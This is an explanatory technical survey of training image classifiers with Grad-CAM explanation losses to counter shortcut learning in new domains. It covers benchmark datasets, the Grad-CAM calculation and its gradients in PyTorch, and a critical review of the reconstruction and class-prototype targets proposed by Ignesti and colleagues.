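# Training image classifiers on their own Grad-CAM maps to improve accuracy in new domains

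## Why classifiers fail in new domains, and how a heatmap could help

An image classifier is a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers do this well on pictures that resemble their training data but badly on pictures from elsewhere. For example, if a network is trained to tell waterbirds such as gulls from landbirds, and nearly every gull in the training data sits in front of water, the network can get most answers right by detecting water. It will then call a gull in a bamboo forest a landbird. A heatmap can show which image regions raise the network's score for a class. Researchers normally draw this map after training to inspect the result, but one proposed remedy is to compute it during training and penalise the network when the map looks wrong.

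For *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto oceans, lakes and forests. They deliberately put 95% of the training waterbirds on water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds on land, so only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network with 50 layers, reached 97.3% average accuracy on test images, but only 60.0% on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. The same network had classified every training image correctly, including those 56, so the training results did not reveal the problem.

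The training method was empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the ordinary one and the standard baseline. ERM looks for the network f that makes the average loss over the n training images as small as possible:

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an image, yᵢ is its label, and ℓ measures how wrong the prediction is. A correct answer lowers this average by the same amount whether the classifier relied on the bird or the water.

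Water is a shortcut in this example because it predicts the label in the training data but not in the new domain. A domain is a source of images with its own style, backgrounds or equipment, such as photographs, sketches or one hospital's scanner. A confounder is a labelled attribute that correlates with the class in training and can serve as a shortcut, such as background type if the dataset records it for each image. The distinction between shortcuts and confounders matters because some of the methods need confounder labels, which most training sets lack.

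Shortcuts can be hard to spot. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a pneumonia classifier that worked on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data but did surprisingly badly on scans from other hospitals. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because some hospitals had more cases. The paper also describes a small network trained to separate stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have separated them by shape, location or the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. It used location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed.

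Nothing in those labelled images favours shape over location, so more images of the same kind would not have helped. Choosing between the two requires other information, which could come from a heatmap together with a statement of what the heatmap should look like.

Large pretrained models have the problem too. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, ran three of them on the bird images without any further training. CLIP, which matches images to text, got 31.5% on its worst combination of bird and background, and the segmentation model SAM 3 got 38.0%. Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model whose prompt told it to ignore the background, got 70.6%. (Some of those errors may come from not knowing which species count as waterbirds.)

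### Three kinds of shift

Claims that a method "generalises" can refer to quite different tests. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *WILDS*, a collection of real-world test sets, give a clean way to separate two of them. They treat all data as a mixture of domains, where domain d has its own distribution P_d and a weight q_d:

P = Σ q_d P_d

With an unseen domain, the test data come from domains that were absent from training. For example, a tumour classifier may be trained on slides from some hospitals and tested on slides from another, where it is usually scored by average accuracy. With a changed mix of known groups, every test domain also occurs in training, but in a different proportion. The bird images are an example, because the training set includes very few waterbirds on land. The distinction blurs when a test domain hardly ever occurs in training.

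The remaining kind of shift is image corruption, where the pictures are of the same sort as before but have noise or similar damage added, as in the test set ImageNet-C. Koh and colleagues cite evidence that models can withstand corruption and still fail when the dataset changes, and that a method that helps on a standard vision dataset can consistently hurt performance on satellite images. So a gain on noisy photographs is weak evidence of a gain on sketches.

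For a changed mix of groups, average accuracy is a poor measure. Researchers define a group g as one combination of class and confounder, and report worst-group accuracy:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of (accuracy on group g)

The bird dataset's training set has four groups: 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. Sagawa and colleagues weight their average accuracy by these proportions, so a network that misclassified every waterbird on land would lose about one percentage point of average accuracy, while its worst-group accuracy would be zero.

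### The test sets

Six datasets carry most of the evidence on training with heatmaps.

PACS and VLCS are image datasets used to test classifiers on unseen domains. Researchers usually train on all domains but one, test on the one left out, and repeat for each domain. Li, Yang and colleagues (2017) built PACS for *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* because they thought VLCS was too easy. PACS has 9,991 images in seven classes, such as dog, guitar and house, and its four domains are photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. VLCS has 10,729 images in five classes, all of them photographs. Its four domains are older photo collections that differ in how people gathered and framed the pictures.

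Terra Incognita, another unseen-domain test, consists of camera-trap photographs of wild animals, and each camera location is a domain. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) uses camera traps because each camera stays in one place, so its background hardly changes between pictures. A network can easily learn that background along with the animals. The commonly used version of the dataset has four locations, ten classes and 24,788 images.

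Waterbirds, the bird dataset described above, tests a changed mix of groups. Three of its species are labeled "waterbird" but should be landbirds, which *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) corrects for. A harsher variant has no training images of waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Roder and Schweighofer found that removing those images lowered ERM's worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 33.4%.

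Coloured MNIST contains handwritten digits in two classes and two colours. The digit's shape predicts the label only 75% of the time because the dataset's makers added noise to the labels. Colour is a better predictor in the first two domains, at 90% and 80%, but the pairing of colour and label flips in the third. A network trained on the first two domains should score about 10% on the third if it uses only colour, which is what ERM scores.

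Spawrious falls between the two kinds of shift. For *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) used a text-to-image model to generate about 152,000 pictures of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In the one-to-one version, 97% or 87% of each breed's training images show it on its own usual background, and the test images show it on another breed's usual background. In the many-to-many version, two breeds share two backgrounds in training, the other two breeds share another two, and the two pairs of breeds swap backgrounds for the test. Every test background appears in training, but never with the breed shown on it in the test.

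*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) tested ERM on four of these datasets and found it hard to beat. The paper used one careful procedure throughout, choosing all training settings without looking at the test domain.

| Test set | What changes at test time | ERM accuracy on each held-out domain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | Style of picture | Art 88.1, cartoon 77.9, photo 97.8, sketch 79.1 |
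| VLCS | Photo collection | Caltech101 97.6, LabelMe 63.3, SUN09 72.2, VOC2007 76.4 |
| Terra Incognita | Camera location | L100 50.8, L38 42.5, L43 57.9, L46 37.6 |
| Coloured MNIST | How colour goes with the label | 72.7 and 73.2; flipped pairing 10.0 |

The rule about settings greatly affects scores. On the flipped colours, a rival method, invariant risk minimisation, scored 10.1% under the same rule. It scored 65.2% when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings using the test domain.

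Baseline results also vary between papers. ERM averages 85.7% on PACS in the 2020 measurements and 83.8% in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), whose ERM figures for Terra Incognita match the 2020 ones exactly and presumably come from there. On Waterbirds, Sagawa and colleagues got 60.0% worst-group accuracy from ERM after full training and 6.7% after a single pass through the data. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) reports 23.7%, plus or minus 21 points, with altered group proportions. On the hardest Spawrious split, no method in the original 2023 tests reached 70% with a pretrained ResNet-50, but *eX2L* reports 77.4% for plain ERM, also with a pretrained ResNet-50. A method's score therefore means little unless it is compared with the baseline from the same paper, and a gain of one or two points on PACS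 is no larger than the difference between published ERM results.

### Putting the map into the loss

A saliency map is a grid that gives each region of an image a value for its influence on the network's output. Grad-CAM makes a coarse one by weighting a layer's feature maps (the grids of values that the layer's channels produce) by their average gradient for one class and keeping the positive part. Training on such a map means adding a term to the ordinary loss:

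total loss = classification loss + λ × distance(map, target)

The added term is the explanation loss. The number λ sets its weight, and λ = 0 gives ERM. *From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses this general form and names two common distances: the sum of absolute differences, and binary cross-entropy, which treats every cell of the map as a yes-or-no prediction. The target is used only during training, so the finished classifier needs only an image.

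Most of the variety in the literature lies in the target. Researchers have tried:

- the input image itself, or a class prototype, here the pixelwise average of all images of one class;
- a bounding box or mask drawn by people, where a mask is a grid marking which pixels belong to the object or are relevant to the label;
- a mask made by another model, either a general-purpose segmenter or, as in Hong and colleagues' method, a small network that learns its masks alongside the classifier;
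- another map that ought to agree, such as the classifier's own map for an altered copy of the image, or the map of a second network;
- a map to stay away from. Medina and colleagues train a second classifier to predict the confounder and penalise the first one when the two maps overlap, so here the loss falls as the distance grows.

These targets provide very different amounts of information. A hand-drawn mask shows the network where the bird is, which the label alone doesn't, and this could help it learn to rely on the bird rather than the water. A second classifier trained on confounder labels provides comparable information. The input image doesn't, because a photograph of a gull at sea also contains the sea. Agreement between two versions of an image doesn't obviously help either, because a network can rely on water in both. If these last two targets improve accuracy in new domains,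 it must be for some reason other than showing the network where to look.

### What has to be true for this to work

The hypothesis behind all of these losses is a chain of three claims:

1. The map shows what the network uses.
2. Lowering the explanation loss changes what the network uses.
3. The region that the target favours still predicts the label in the new domain.

Hong and colleagues offer a proof that a well-guided model should be more stable across domains. They split each image into object and background, and define a well-guided model as one whose output barely responds to the background. If two images show the same object on different backgrounds, this model's output changes less than that of a model sensitive to the whole image. They then bound the change in error between domains, assuming that the object predicts the label equally well in both. The mathematics is fine, but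 the proof assumes both this stable link between object and label and the model's insensitivity to the background. It is in doubt whether an explanation loss on a Grad-CAM map produces that insensitivity.

A heatmap may not show what the network's output depends on. The degree to which it does is called faithfulness. If a network relies on water but its map highlights the bird, a loss that rewards maps for highlighting the bird won't correct the reliance on water.

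Even if the map is faithful at the start of training, the loss may not change what the network uses. Training adjusts the weights in whatever way lowers the total loss, and changing the map alone may lower it more than giving up a useful shortcut would. However, *AIM* (Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier findings that networks which depend on shortcuts also learn some genuine features, so a network trained to stop relying on the water may be able to use those instead.

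Whether the favoured region stays predictive depends on the domain, and the camera-trap results give a rough idea of how much removing the background could help. Beery and colleagues trained one classifier on whole images and another on images cropped to a box around the animal. Cropping removes most of the background, which an explanation loss can't guarantee. At new locations, it cut the error from 41% to 20%. It also cut the error at familiar locations, from 19% to 8%, so part of the benefit probably came from having a larger animal in view. Even with cropping, the error rate was more than twice as high at new locations as at familiar ones. Some of the cameras used infrared and others a white flash, so the animal itself looks different from place to place.

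Another difficulty is that a heatmap shows which region a classifier relies on, but not which feature of that region. In Coloured MNIST, the shortcut is the digit's colour, which occupies the same pixels as its shape. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks classify as an elephant. A heatmap centred on that cat would match any mask of the animal even though the classification is wrong.

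## Computing a Grad-CAM map inside the training loop

Grad-CAM starts from a layer's feature maps, each of which shows where one learned pattern occurs in the image. The last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 produces 2,048 feature maps of 7 × 7 cells from a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. One map might respond to beaks and another to ripples on water. Grad-CAM uses the gradient of the class score to measure how much each pattern matters for the class "waterbird", because the feature maps alone don't show this. Training on the resulting Grad-CAM map also requires backpropagating the explanation loss through the whole calculation to the network's weights, which some common ways of computing the map prevent.

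### From feature maps to a heatmap

Let A_k(i, j) be the value in row i and column j of feature map k. Let y be the network's score for the chosen class before softmax, the function that converts scores into probabilities. The calculation then has six steps:

1. Take the gradient of the score with respect to every cell, ∂y/∂A_k(i, j). This is the rate at which the score rises as the cell's value rises.
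2. Average that gradient over the Z cells of each feature map, which gives one weight per feature map: α_k = (1/Z) Σ ∂y/∂A_k(i, j).
3. Add up the feature maps using these weights: M(i, j) = Σ_k α_k A_k(i, j).
4. Replace negative values with zero, an operation called ReLU: R(i, j) = max(0, M(i, j)).
5. Rescale the map to run from 0 to 1: N(i, j) = (R(i, j) − min R) / (max R − min R).
6. Enlarge it to the size of the image, usually by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring cells.

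*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) defines the method as the first four steps. The other two are for displaying the map, but they also affect training if the explanation loss uses the rescaled or enlarged map. Averaging in step 2 discards differences between cells, which can make the map wrong in some networks.

Grad-CAM applies a ReLU to the map because negative cells probably belong to other classes in the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues tested the ReLU on ImageNet by drawing a box around the brightest region of the map and comparing it with the object's true position. The localization error was 59.7% with the ReLU and 75.0% without it.

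Training code also has to choose which class to compute the map for. Visualisation tools often use the class the network predicts, but early in training that is often the wrong one. Medina and colleagues use the score of the true label instead. If a two-class network has only one output, they reverse its sign for images of the negative class.

### A worked example

Take a layer with only two feature maps, each with 2 × 2 cells. Each inner pair of brackets is a row:

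A₁ = [[4, 0], [0, 0]] and A₂ = [[0, 0], [0, 4]]

Suppose that the averaged gradients are α₁ = 0.5 and α₂ = −0.5, so the first pattern counts for the class and the second counts against it. The map is then:

- weighted sum: M = [[2, 0], [0, −2]]
- after ReLU: R = [[2, 0], [0, 0]]
- after rescaling: N = [[1, 0], [0, 0]]

If the object fills the top row of the image, the target mask is [[1, 1], [0, 0]]. The map differs from the target only in the top-right cell, so the mean squared error is (0² + 1² + 0² + 0²)/4 = 0.25.

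The bottom-right cell gets no gradient from this loss. Raising it from −2 to −1.9 changes nothing, because the ReLU still outputs zero. This would be equally true if the target had a 1 in that cell. An explanation loss on a Grad-CAM map therefore has no direct way to turn evidence against a class into evidence for it. (It can do so indirectly, since a convolutional layer applies the same filters everywhere and a change made for one cell affects the others.)

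The top-right cell's value before the ReLU is exactly 0, where the function has a corner and software conventionally uses a slope of zero. The loss with these numbers is 0.25, but the network gets no gradient from it. If the cell held 0.2 instead, its rescaled value would be 0.1, the loss would be 0.2025, and training would push the cell upwards. Real feature maps rarely produce exact zeros in the weighted sum, but they produce plenty of negative values.

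### The older method inside Grad-CAM

In a ResNet, only two operations separate the last feature maps from the class score. Global average pooling reduces each feature map to its mean, and one linear layer combines the means using a weight w_k for each feature map and a bias b:

y = b + Σ_k w_k × (1/Z) Σ A_k(i, j)

The gradient of y with respect to any cell of feature map k is w_k/Z. It is the same in every cell, so averaging changes nothing and α_k = w_k/Z. The weighted sum becomes:

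M(i, j) = (1/Z) Σ_k w_k A_k(i, j)

Apart from the factor 1/Z, this is the class activation map (CAM) that Zhou, Khosla and colleagues had already proposed for such networks in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (2015). The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the same derivation and points out that the factor disappears when the map is rescaled. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020) proposes a variant that multiplies each cell by its own gradient instead of an average. In this kind of network, it gives the same map.

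Before the ReLU, the cells of M add up to Σ_k w_k × (1/Z) Σ A_k(i, j), which is y − b. Each cell's value is therefore its share of the class score minus the bias. Zhou and colleagues set the bias to zero, so their map adds up to the score.

The later steps remove much of this, as the worked example shows. If the example came from a network of this kind, the linear layer's weights would be 2 and −2, and the cells of M would add up to 2 − 2 = 0. The evidence for the class and the evidence against it would cancel, leaving only the bias in the class score. Yet the finished heatmap has one cell at full brightness and shows none of the evidence against the class.

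A network like this needs no gradient call to make its map, because the weights are already in the linear layer. *AR2* (Zhang, Wang and Zhao, 2025) uses this property in training. It trains ResNets to keep the map of a corrupted photograph close to the map that a frozen copy of the original network produces for the clean version. The maps in its loss have no ReLU, so cells with negative values get a gradient too.

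Grad-CAM is needed when more layers follow the feature maps, as in the older network VGG-16. To use CAM on VGG-16, Zhou and colleagues had to replace those layers and retrain the network. Selvaraju and colleagues report that this lowered classification accuracy on ImageNet by about three percentage points.

### What reaches the network's weights

Let θ stand for any weight in the network. By the product rule, the map before the ReLU changes with θ as follows:

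∂M/∂θ = Σ_k (α_k ∂A_k/∂θ + A_k ∂α_k/∂θ)

The α_k ∂A_k/∂θ term changes the feature maps, for example by making the network respond less to water. Training software computes it as it would for any other loss. The A_k ∂α_k/∂θ term changes how much each feature map counts. Since α_k is itself a gradient, ∂α_k/∂θ involves second-order derivatives.

Keeping them requires only one setting in PyTorch, a widely used deep-learning library. Its function *torch.autograd.grad* returns the gradient of one quantity with respect to another. With create_graph=True, it also records how it computed that gradient, so that the software can differentiate it again. With create_graph=False, the default, α_k is detached, meaning it enters the loss as a fixed number. The feature maps can still carry a gradient, so a loss on the map still trains the network.

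Medina and colleagues detach the gradients in eX2L to avoid computing second-order derivatives. The effect depends on what lies between the feature maps and the score. With only pooling and a linear layer, α_k is w_k/Z, which depends only on the linear layer's weight. The convolutional layers then get the same gradient from the explanation loss whether or not α_k is detached. The only difference is that a detached loss can't adjust w_k. It can dim the water on the map only by weakening the water feature, while an attached loss could also lower that feature's weight in the classifier. Either change would reduce the network's reliance on the feature. Medina and colleagues use a ResNet-50, so if they take the map from the output of its final block, detaching probably saves little computation. Zhang and colleagues also prevent training on maps from changing the linear layer, in their case by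 freezing it.

Whether α_k stays attached matters more when there are further layers between the feature maps and the class score. If these are ordinary layers with ReLUs, α_k depends on all of their weights, and a loss with α_k attached can change any of them. If they contain smooth functions or attention, α_k also changes with the feature maps, and second-order derivatives flow back into the convolutional layers. The same happens if the code differentiates the class probability instead of the score, because softmax is a smooth function.

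Schöttl (2020) timed the attached version in *A light-weight method to foster the (Grad)CAM interpretability and explainability*, using a ResNet-50 with two dense layers at the end and a loss that favors maps concentrated on a few cells. An epoch, one pass through the training data, took 8 minutes 22 seconds, compared with 4 minutes 35 seconds for ordinary training. Both figures include testing and logging.

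The detached version in eX2L is no faster relative to its baseline. On the hardest Spawrious split, its epochs took 404 seconds, compared with 207 for ERM. But eX2L also trains a second ResNet-50 at the same time, which would roughly double the time even without any maps. Neither comparison isolates the time added by second-order derivatives, which would require timing one network with the setting on and off. Recording the gradient calculation also takes much more memory than just keeping the original one, according to a user in the PyTorch forum thread *What's the difference between retain_graph and create_graph?*.

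### Hooks and direct gradient calls

Most visualisation code collects the feature maps and gradients with hooks, which are functions that run whenever data or gradients pass through a chosen layer. For example, the Grad-CAM code in AiTLAS, an open-source toolbox for satellite images, uses one hook to save the feature maps during the forward pass and another to save the gradients during a full backward pass from the class score.

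This works well for inspecting a trained network, but copying it into a training loop causes two problems. The first is that AiTLAS detaches the feature maps and gradients and converts them to ordinary arrays. A loss computed on the resulting map is therefore disconnected from the network, and adding it to the classification loss raises the reported total but has no effect on the weights.

The other problem is that a full backward pass computes the gradient of the class score for every weight in the network and adds it to the stored gradients that the optimiser uses for training. Unless the programmer clears it, this gradient will also shift the class score at the next update, even though it isn't part of the gradient of any loss.

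Earlier work by Ignesti, Moroni and Martinelli used hooks and processed one image at a time. *Batch-CAM* (2025) replaces the hooks with a direct call to torch.autograd.grad, passing in the class scores and the feature maps. The call returns the gradient instead of adding it to the training gradients, and it stops at the feature maps, so it doesn't run back through the convolutional layers. In a ResNet, it goes through only one linear layer and a pooling step, which takes almost no computation.

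A single call can also cover a whole batch, because the code sums all the images' class scores and differentiates the sum. In these last layers each image's score depends only on its own feature maps, so the gradients stay separate.

Ignesti and colleagues call the overhead negligible, reasoning that training takes virtually the same number of arithmetic operations with the maps as without them. That is plausible for their ResNet-18, though an operation count isn't a measurement of time. They don't specify create_graph when they describe the call, and PyTorch's default would detach the Grad-CAM weights.

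They also criticize hooks for needing retain_graph=True, which keeps the record of the forward calculation in memory after a gradient call. A direct call usually needs it too, because the main training step still has to go back through the same record. The eX2L code uses a direct call and sets retain_graph=True. Most of the saving therefore comes from the shorter backward path and from handling the batch at once. Hooks also work in training if they save the live feature maps instead of detached copies.

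### Coarse grids

Each cell of a 7 × 7 map covers about 2% of the image, and each cell of a 3 × 3 map covers 11%. Enlarging the map to the image's size makes it look smoother but adds no information. If a cell contains both a gull's feet and the water around them, a loss on this map can't reward one and penalise the other. A detailed mask also leaves an error along the object's edges that the network can't remove. Shrinking the mask to the map's grid removes detail that the map can't represent.

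Ignesti and colleagues trained on images of 28 × 28 pixels, and their deeper networks produced 3 × 3 maps, which they found too coarse to analyse. They enlarged the images to 112 × 112 and trained again. Enlarging the images adds no detail, but it gives the maps more cells.

Another option is to take the map from a layer with a finer grid. Zhou and colleagues removed several of the last layers of GoogLeNet, an older convolutional network, which changed its map from 7 × 7 to 14 × 14. They then added one new convolutional layer. Measured on the five most likely classes, the localisation error on ImageNet fell from 49.3% to 43.0%, but the classification error rose from 11.3% to 13.2%. Taking the map from an earlier layer of an unchanged network works less well. Selvaraju and colleagues found that maps located objects progressively worse in earlier layers, whose cells respond to small local patterns.

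### Rescaling each map

Min-max scaling, the usual form of step 5, sets the brightest cell of every map to 1 and the darkest to 0, however strong the evidence was. In Schöttl's example, a photograph of a dog, the raw map was nearly flat, with values between 1.03 and 1.36, but the scaled map ranged from 0 to 1. An explanation loss on scaled maps therefore can't distinguish a network that relies heavily on one region from a network that only slightly prefers it.

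It also can't train a network to highlight nothing. If an image contains no relevant object and its mask is empty, the brightest cell still gets a 1, unless the map has no positive cells, in which case the formula divides zero by zero. Code such as AiTLAS avoids this by adding a tiny constant to the denominator. The map is then all zeros, but the ReLU blocks the gradient everywhere.

Scaling also makes the cells depend on one another. In the version of the worked example where the top-right cell holds 0.2, the top-left cell is already at its target of 1. Training still pushes the top-left cell down slightly while pushing the top-right cell up, because the top-right cell's scaled value is its unscaled value divided by the top-left cell's.

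Medina and colleagues scale each image's map separately to avoid very large gradients, but scaling can also cause them. The formula divides by max R − min R, so when the raw values span 2, raising an intermediate cell by 0.01 raises its scaled value by 0.005. When they span only 0.01, the same change could move a cell from the bottom of the scale to the top. Images with almost flat maps can therefore dominate the explanation loss.

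It also matters whether the ReLU comes before the normalisation. In *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2021) studied class activation maps without a ReLU, where the lowest value is usually negative. They found that with min-max scaling, a single very low cell could brighten the rest of the map until almost the whole image counted as the object. Dividing by the maximum instead, which leaves negative values below zero, improved plain CAM's localisation score by an average of 1.1 to 1.4 points on each of three datasets. After a ReLU the problem mostly disappears, because min-max scaling just divides by the maximum as long as at least one cell is zero.

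Without the ReLU, min-max scaling in the worked example turns [[2, 0], [0, −2]] into [[1, 0.5], [0.5, 0]], so two cells with no evidence either way appear at half brightness. The error against the same target falls from 0.25 to 0.125, although the network hasn't changed. Explanation losses from papers that scale their maps differently are therefore not comparable.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer has no convolutional feature maps. It cuts the image into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. Many versions add a class token, which gathers information from the patches and which the network uses to make its prediction. The simplest way to get a Grad-CAM map is to arrange the patch tokens in the same layout as the patches. AiTLAS drops the class token and arranges the other 196 tokens in a 14 × 14 grid. The numbers at any one position in the tokens'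 lists then form one feature map, and the six steps apply unchanged.

If a vision transformer predicts from the class token alone, the patch tokens leaving the last block don't affect the score, so their gradients and the map are zero. The map has to use tokens from before the last attention step, where patch tokens can still affect the class token. Because attention then lies between the map and the score, the map's cells don't add up to the score as they do in a ResNet. Detaching the gradients also removes more of the training signal than it does in a ResNet, because α_k now depends on the tokens.

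A bright cell is also harder to interpret in a transformer. A convolutional layer builds its features from neighbouring pixels, but attention can move information between distant patches, so a token over the bird may carry information about the water. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, review 57 papers on such maps and describe several replacements for the feature maps in transformers. Some methods use the attention from the class token to each patch, while others trace relevance backwards through all the attention layers. They consider attention weights alone an inadequate explanation, partly because information also bypasses attention through the network's shortcut connections. Medina and colleagues tested eX2L only on convolutional networks and left transformers as an open question.

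## Reconstructing the image or a class average from the map

The input image is the easiest target to obtain for a Grad-CAM map, since it needs neither masks nor extra labels. Giacomo Ignesti, Davide Moroni and Massimo Martinelli have tried this in a series of papers. They first trained a network to make its map resemble the input image, and later replaced that target with a class prototype, the average of all images of a class. They used MNIST, which has 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST, which has clothes and shoes in the same format. The input-image target lowered accuracy on digits, and the prototypes made almost no difference. None of the papers tests either target on a new domain.

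### The input image as the target

Ignesti, Martinelli and Moroni (2024), in *You've Got the Wrong Number*, start from the fact that an MNIST image contains only a digit on a black background. They reason that a network that classifies digits should rely on the digit, so its Grad-CAM map should resemble the digit. The bright pixels already form a mask, so nobody has to draw one.

Their network has three convolutional layers, two dense layers and about 391,000 parameters. It produces a 7 × 7 map, which they enlarge to the image's 28 × 28 pixels with bicubic interpolation, a smoother relative of the bilinear kind. They then measure the Euclidean distance D between the enlarged map and the image, which is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels. D goes into a contrastive loss:

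L_contrastive = ½ [Y × D² + (1 − Y) × max(m − D, 0)²]

Contrastive losses normally train on pairs of examples. Y is 1 for similar pairs, which the loss pulls together, and 0 for dissimilar pairs, which it pushes apart until their distance D reaches a preset margin m. Here the pair is an image and its own map, which should always match, so Y should always be 1 and the loss should reduce to D²/2. The papers allow for dissimilar pairs but don't explain what one would be. They also list the image's class label as an input to the loss, without explaining how a digit from 0 to 9 would become a Y of 0 or 1.

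The total loss is the classification loss plus L_contrastive, so λ is 1. This may give the map too much influence. If D covers all 784 pixels and the average squared difference is 0.1, the contrastive loss is about 39. A ten-class network that assigns every class the same probability has a classification loss of only ln 10, or about 2.3.

The contrastive loss also can't reach zero. One cell of the map covers 4 × 4 pixels, and pen strokes are often narrower than that. The researchers also normalise the images before feeding them to the network, which turns black into −0.42 and white into 2.82. If the loss uses these values, a map that runs from 0 to 1 can't match either.

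Even on MNIST, a pixel's brightness doesn't always match its importance for classification. A 3 differs from an 8 by the strokes it lacks on the left, where the pixels are black. If a network correctly uses that gap as evidence, the loss penalizes its map for highlighting it. The target also gives equal weight to all equally bright ink, even ink that doesn't help distinguish two digits, such as the lower half of a 4, which can look just like the lower half of a 9.

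### Accuracy on digits and clothes

On the 10,000 MNIST test images, the network trained with the reconstruction loss scored 98.44% (156 errors), and the same network trained with the classification loss alone scored 99.17% (83 errors). The reconstruction network gave 119 of its correct answers with low confidence, compared with 30 for the other network. Ignesti and colleagues suggest that their loss reduces overfitting without much harm to generalisation, which is hard to reconcile with nearly twice as many test errors. On a small part of Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was about 65% with reconstruction and 64% without.

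Ignesti, Martinelli and Moroni, in *You've Got the Wrong Outfit*, repeated the digit comparison with six random seeds. Accuracy averaged 98.4% with reconstruction and 99.0% without, and ordinary training won in five of the six pairs. (The sixth pair has exactly the same scores as the earlier paper, so it is probably the same run.)

The researchers count faster training as an advantage, since the reconstruction networks finished in 15.5 hours on average and the others in 20. But the reconstruction networks finished earlier because they stopped improving sooner. In the earlier paper, the reconstruction network ran for 9 epochs in 18.9 hours and the ordinary one for 13 epochs in 23.5 hours. Each epoch therefore took about 2.1 hours with reconstruction and 1.8 without it.

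*You've Got the Wrong Outfit* reports conflicting Fashion-MNIST results in its table and text. In the table, the reconstruction networks reached 91.0% test accuracy in 20 hours, and the ordinary networks reached 80.5% in 5 hours. According to the text, reconstruction was ineffective at first, and those networks stopped after about 5 epochs while the ordinary ones kept learning for 14. A higher learning rate and a different optimiser then raised the reconstruction networks' accuracy by about ten points to around 89%, roughly level with ordinary training.

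The most likely explanation is that the labels on the table's two rows are swapped. The 5 hours would then belong to the networks that stopped early, and adding ten points to 80.5% gives about the 89% in the text. If so, reconstruction started ten points behind and caught up only after extra tuning. The paper doesn't report any such tuning for the ordinary networks.

The same paper tries ConvNeXt-Tiny, a more modern convolutional network with 28.6 million parameters, pretrained on ImageNet photographs. With images of 32 × 32 pixels, its last feature maps have a single cell, so the enlarged map is all one shade and can't be used to reconstruct anything. With images of 224 × 224 pixels, the map has 7 × 7 cells, and accuracy on Fashion-MNIST was around 90%.

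It is unclear whether the reconstruction loss had any effect in this experiment. The researchers froze the layers that produce the feature maps and trained only the layers after them, so the loss could act only through the Grad-CAM weights α_k. Their later paper outlines their older code, which computes the gradients without the setting needed to differentiate α_k. If they used that code here, the reconstruction loss had no gradient. This would fit their observation that some of ConvNeXt's maps looked plausible and others bore no relation to the object.

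Both papers argue for reconstruction mainly from how the maps look. After training with the loss, the map for a handwritten 9 shows a recognisable 9, while the ordinary network's map often highlights something harder to interpret. But the network can reconstruct an image accurately and still misclassify it, as it did with one of the Fashion-MNIST examples. It classified another correctly, though it reconstructed only part of the item.

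### Class prototypes and averaged maps

In *Batch-CAM*, which also introduced the direct gradient call, the researchers dropped both the contrastive form and the input image. The target became the class prototype:

P_c = (1/n_c) Σ xᵢ

The sum runs over all n_c images of class c in the training and validation sets, and the code computes it once, before training. The prototype for trousers looks like a blurred pair of trousers. The idea is that maps for images of the same class should resemble one another, and that the common pattern can come from the data without human annotation.

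One version of the loss compares each image's map Mᵢ with the prototype of its class, using a distance d:

total loss = λ_class × classification loss + λ_proto × d(Mᵢ, P_c)

The algorithm in the October 2025 version computes the map for the class that the network predicts, but the loss compares this map with the prototype of the true class. If the network mistakes an ankle boot for a sneaker, the loss pulls the map for "sneaker" towards the shape of an average boot. Computing the map for the true class would avoid this mismatch.

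The other version averages over the batch before making a map. Let N_c be the number of images of class c in the batch, A_{i,k} the k-th feature map of image i, and S_c the score for class c. The averages are:

- feature maps: Ā_k = (1/N_c) Σᵢ A_{i,k}
- gradients: Ḡ_k = (1/N_c) Σᵢ ∂S_c/∂A_{i,k}
- Grad-CAM weights: ᾱ_k = (1/Z) Σ Ḡ_k(u, v), summed over the map's Z cells

The usual weighted sum and ReLU then give a single map for the class, M̄_c = max(0, Σ_k ᾱ_k Ā_k). The explanation loss is the sum of d(M̄_c, P_c) over all classes in the batch.

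This batch loss is much more permissive than the per-image loss. In a ResNet, α_k comes from the final linear layer and is the same for every image of the class, so before the ReLU, the averaged map is the mean of the individual maps. Suppose a batch has two images of a class, with maps [[2, 0], [0, 0]] and [[0, 2], [0, 0]], and the prototype is [[1, 1], [0, 0]]. The mean map equals the prototype, so the batch loss is zero. With the per-image loss, each map would be rescaled to a maximum of 1 and have a mean squared error of 0.25. The batch loss therefore tolerates both healthy variation between images and errors that cancel out.

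Ignesti and colleagues tried three distances with each version. L1 uses absolute differences and L2 uses squared ones, so L2 penalizes one large error more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. For example, one cell that is off by 1 and four cells that are each off by 0.25 both give a total absolute error of 1, but their total squared errors are 1 and 0.25.

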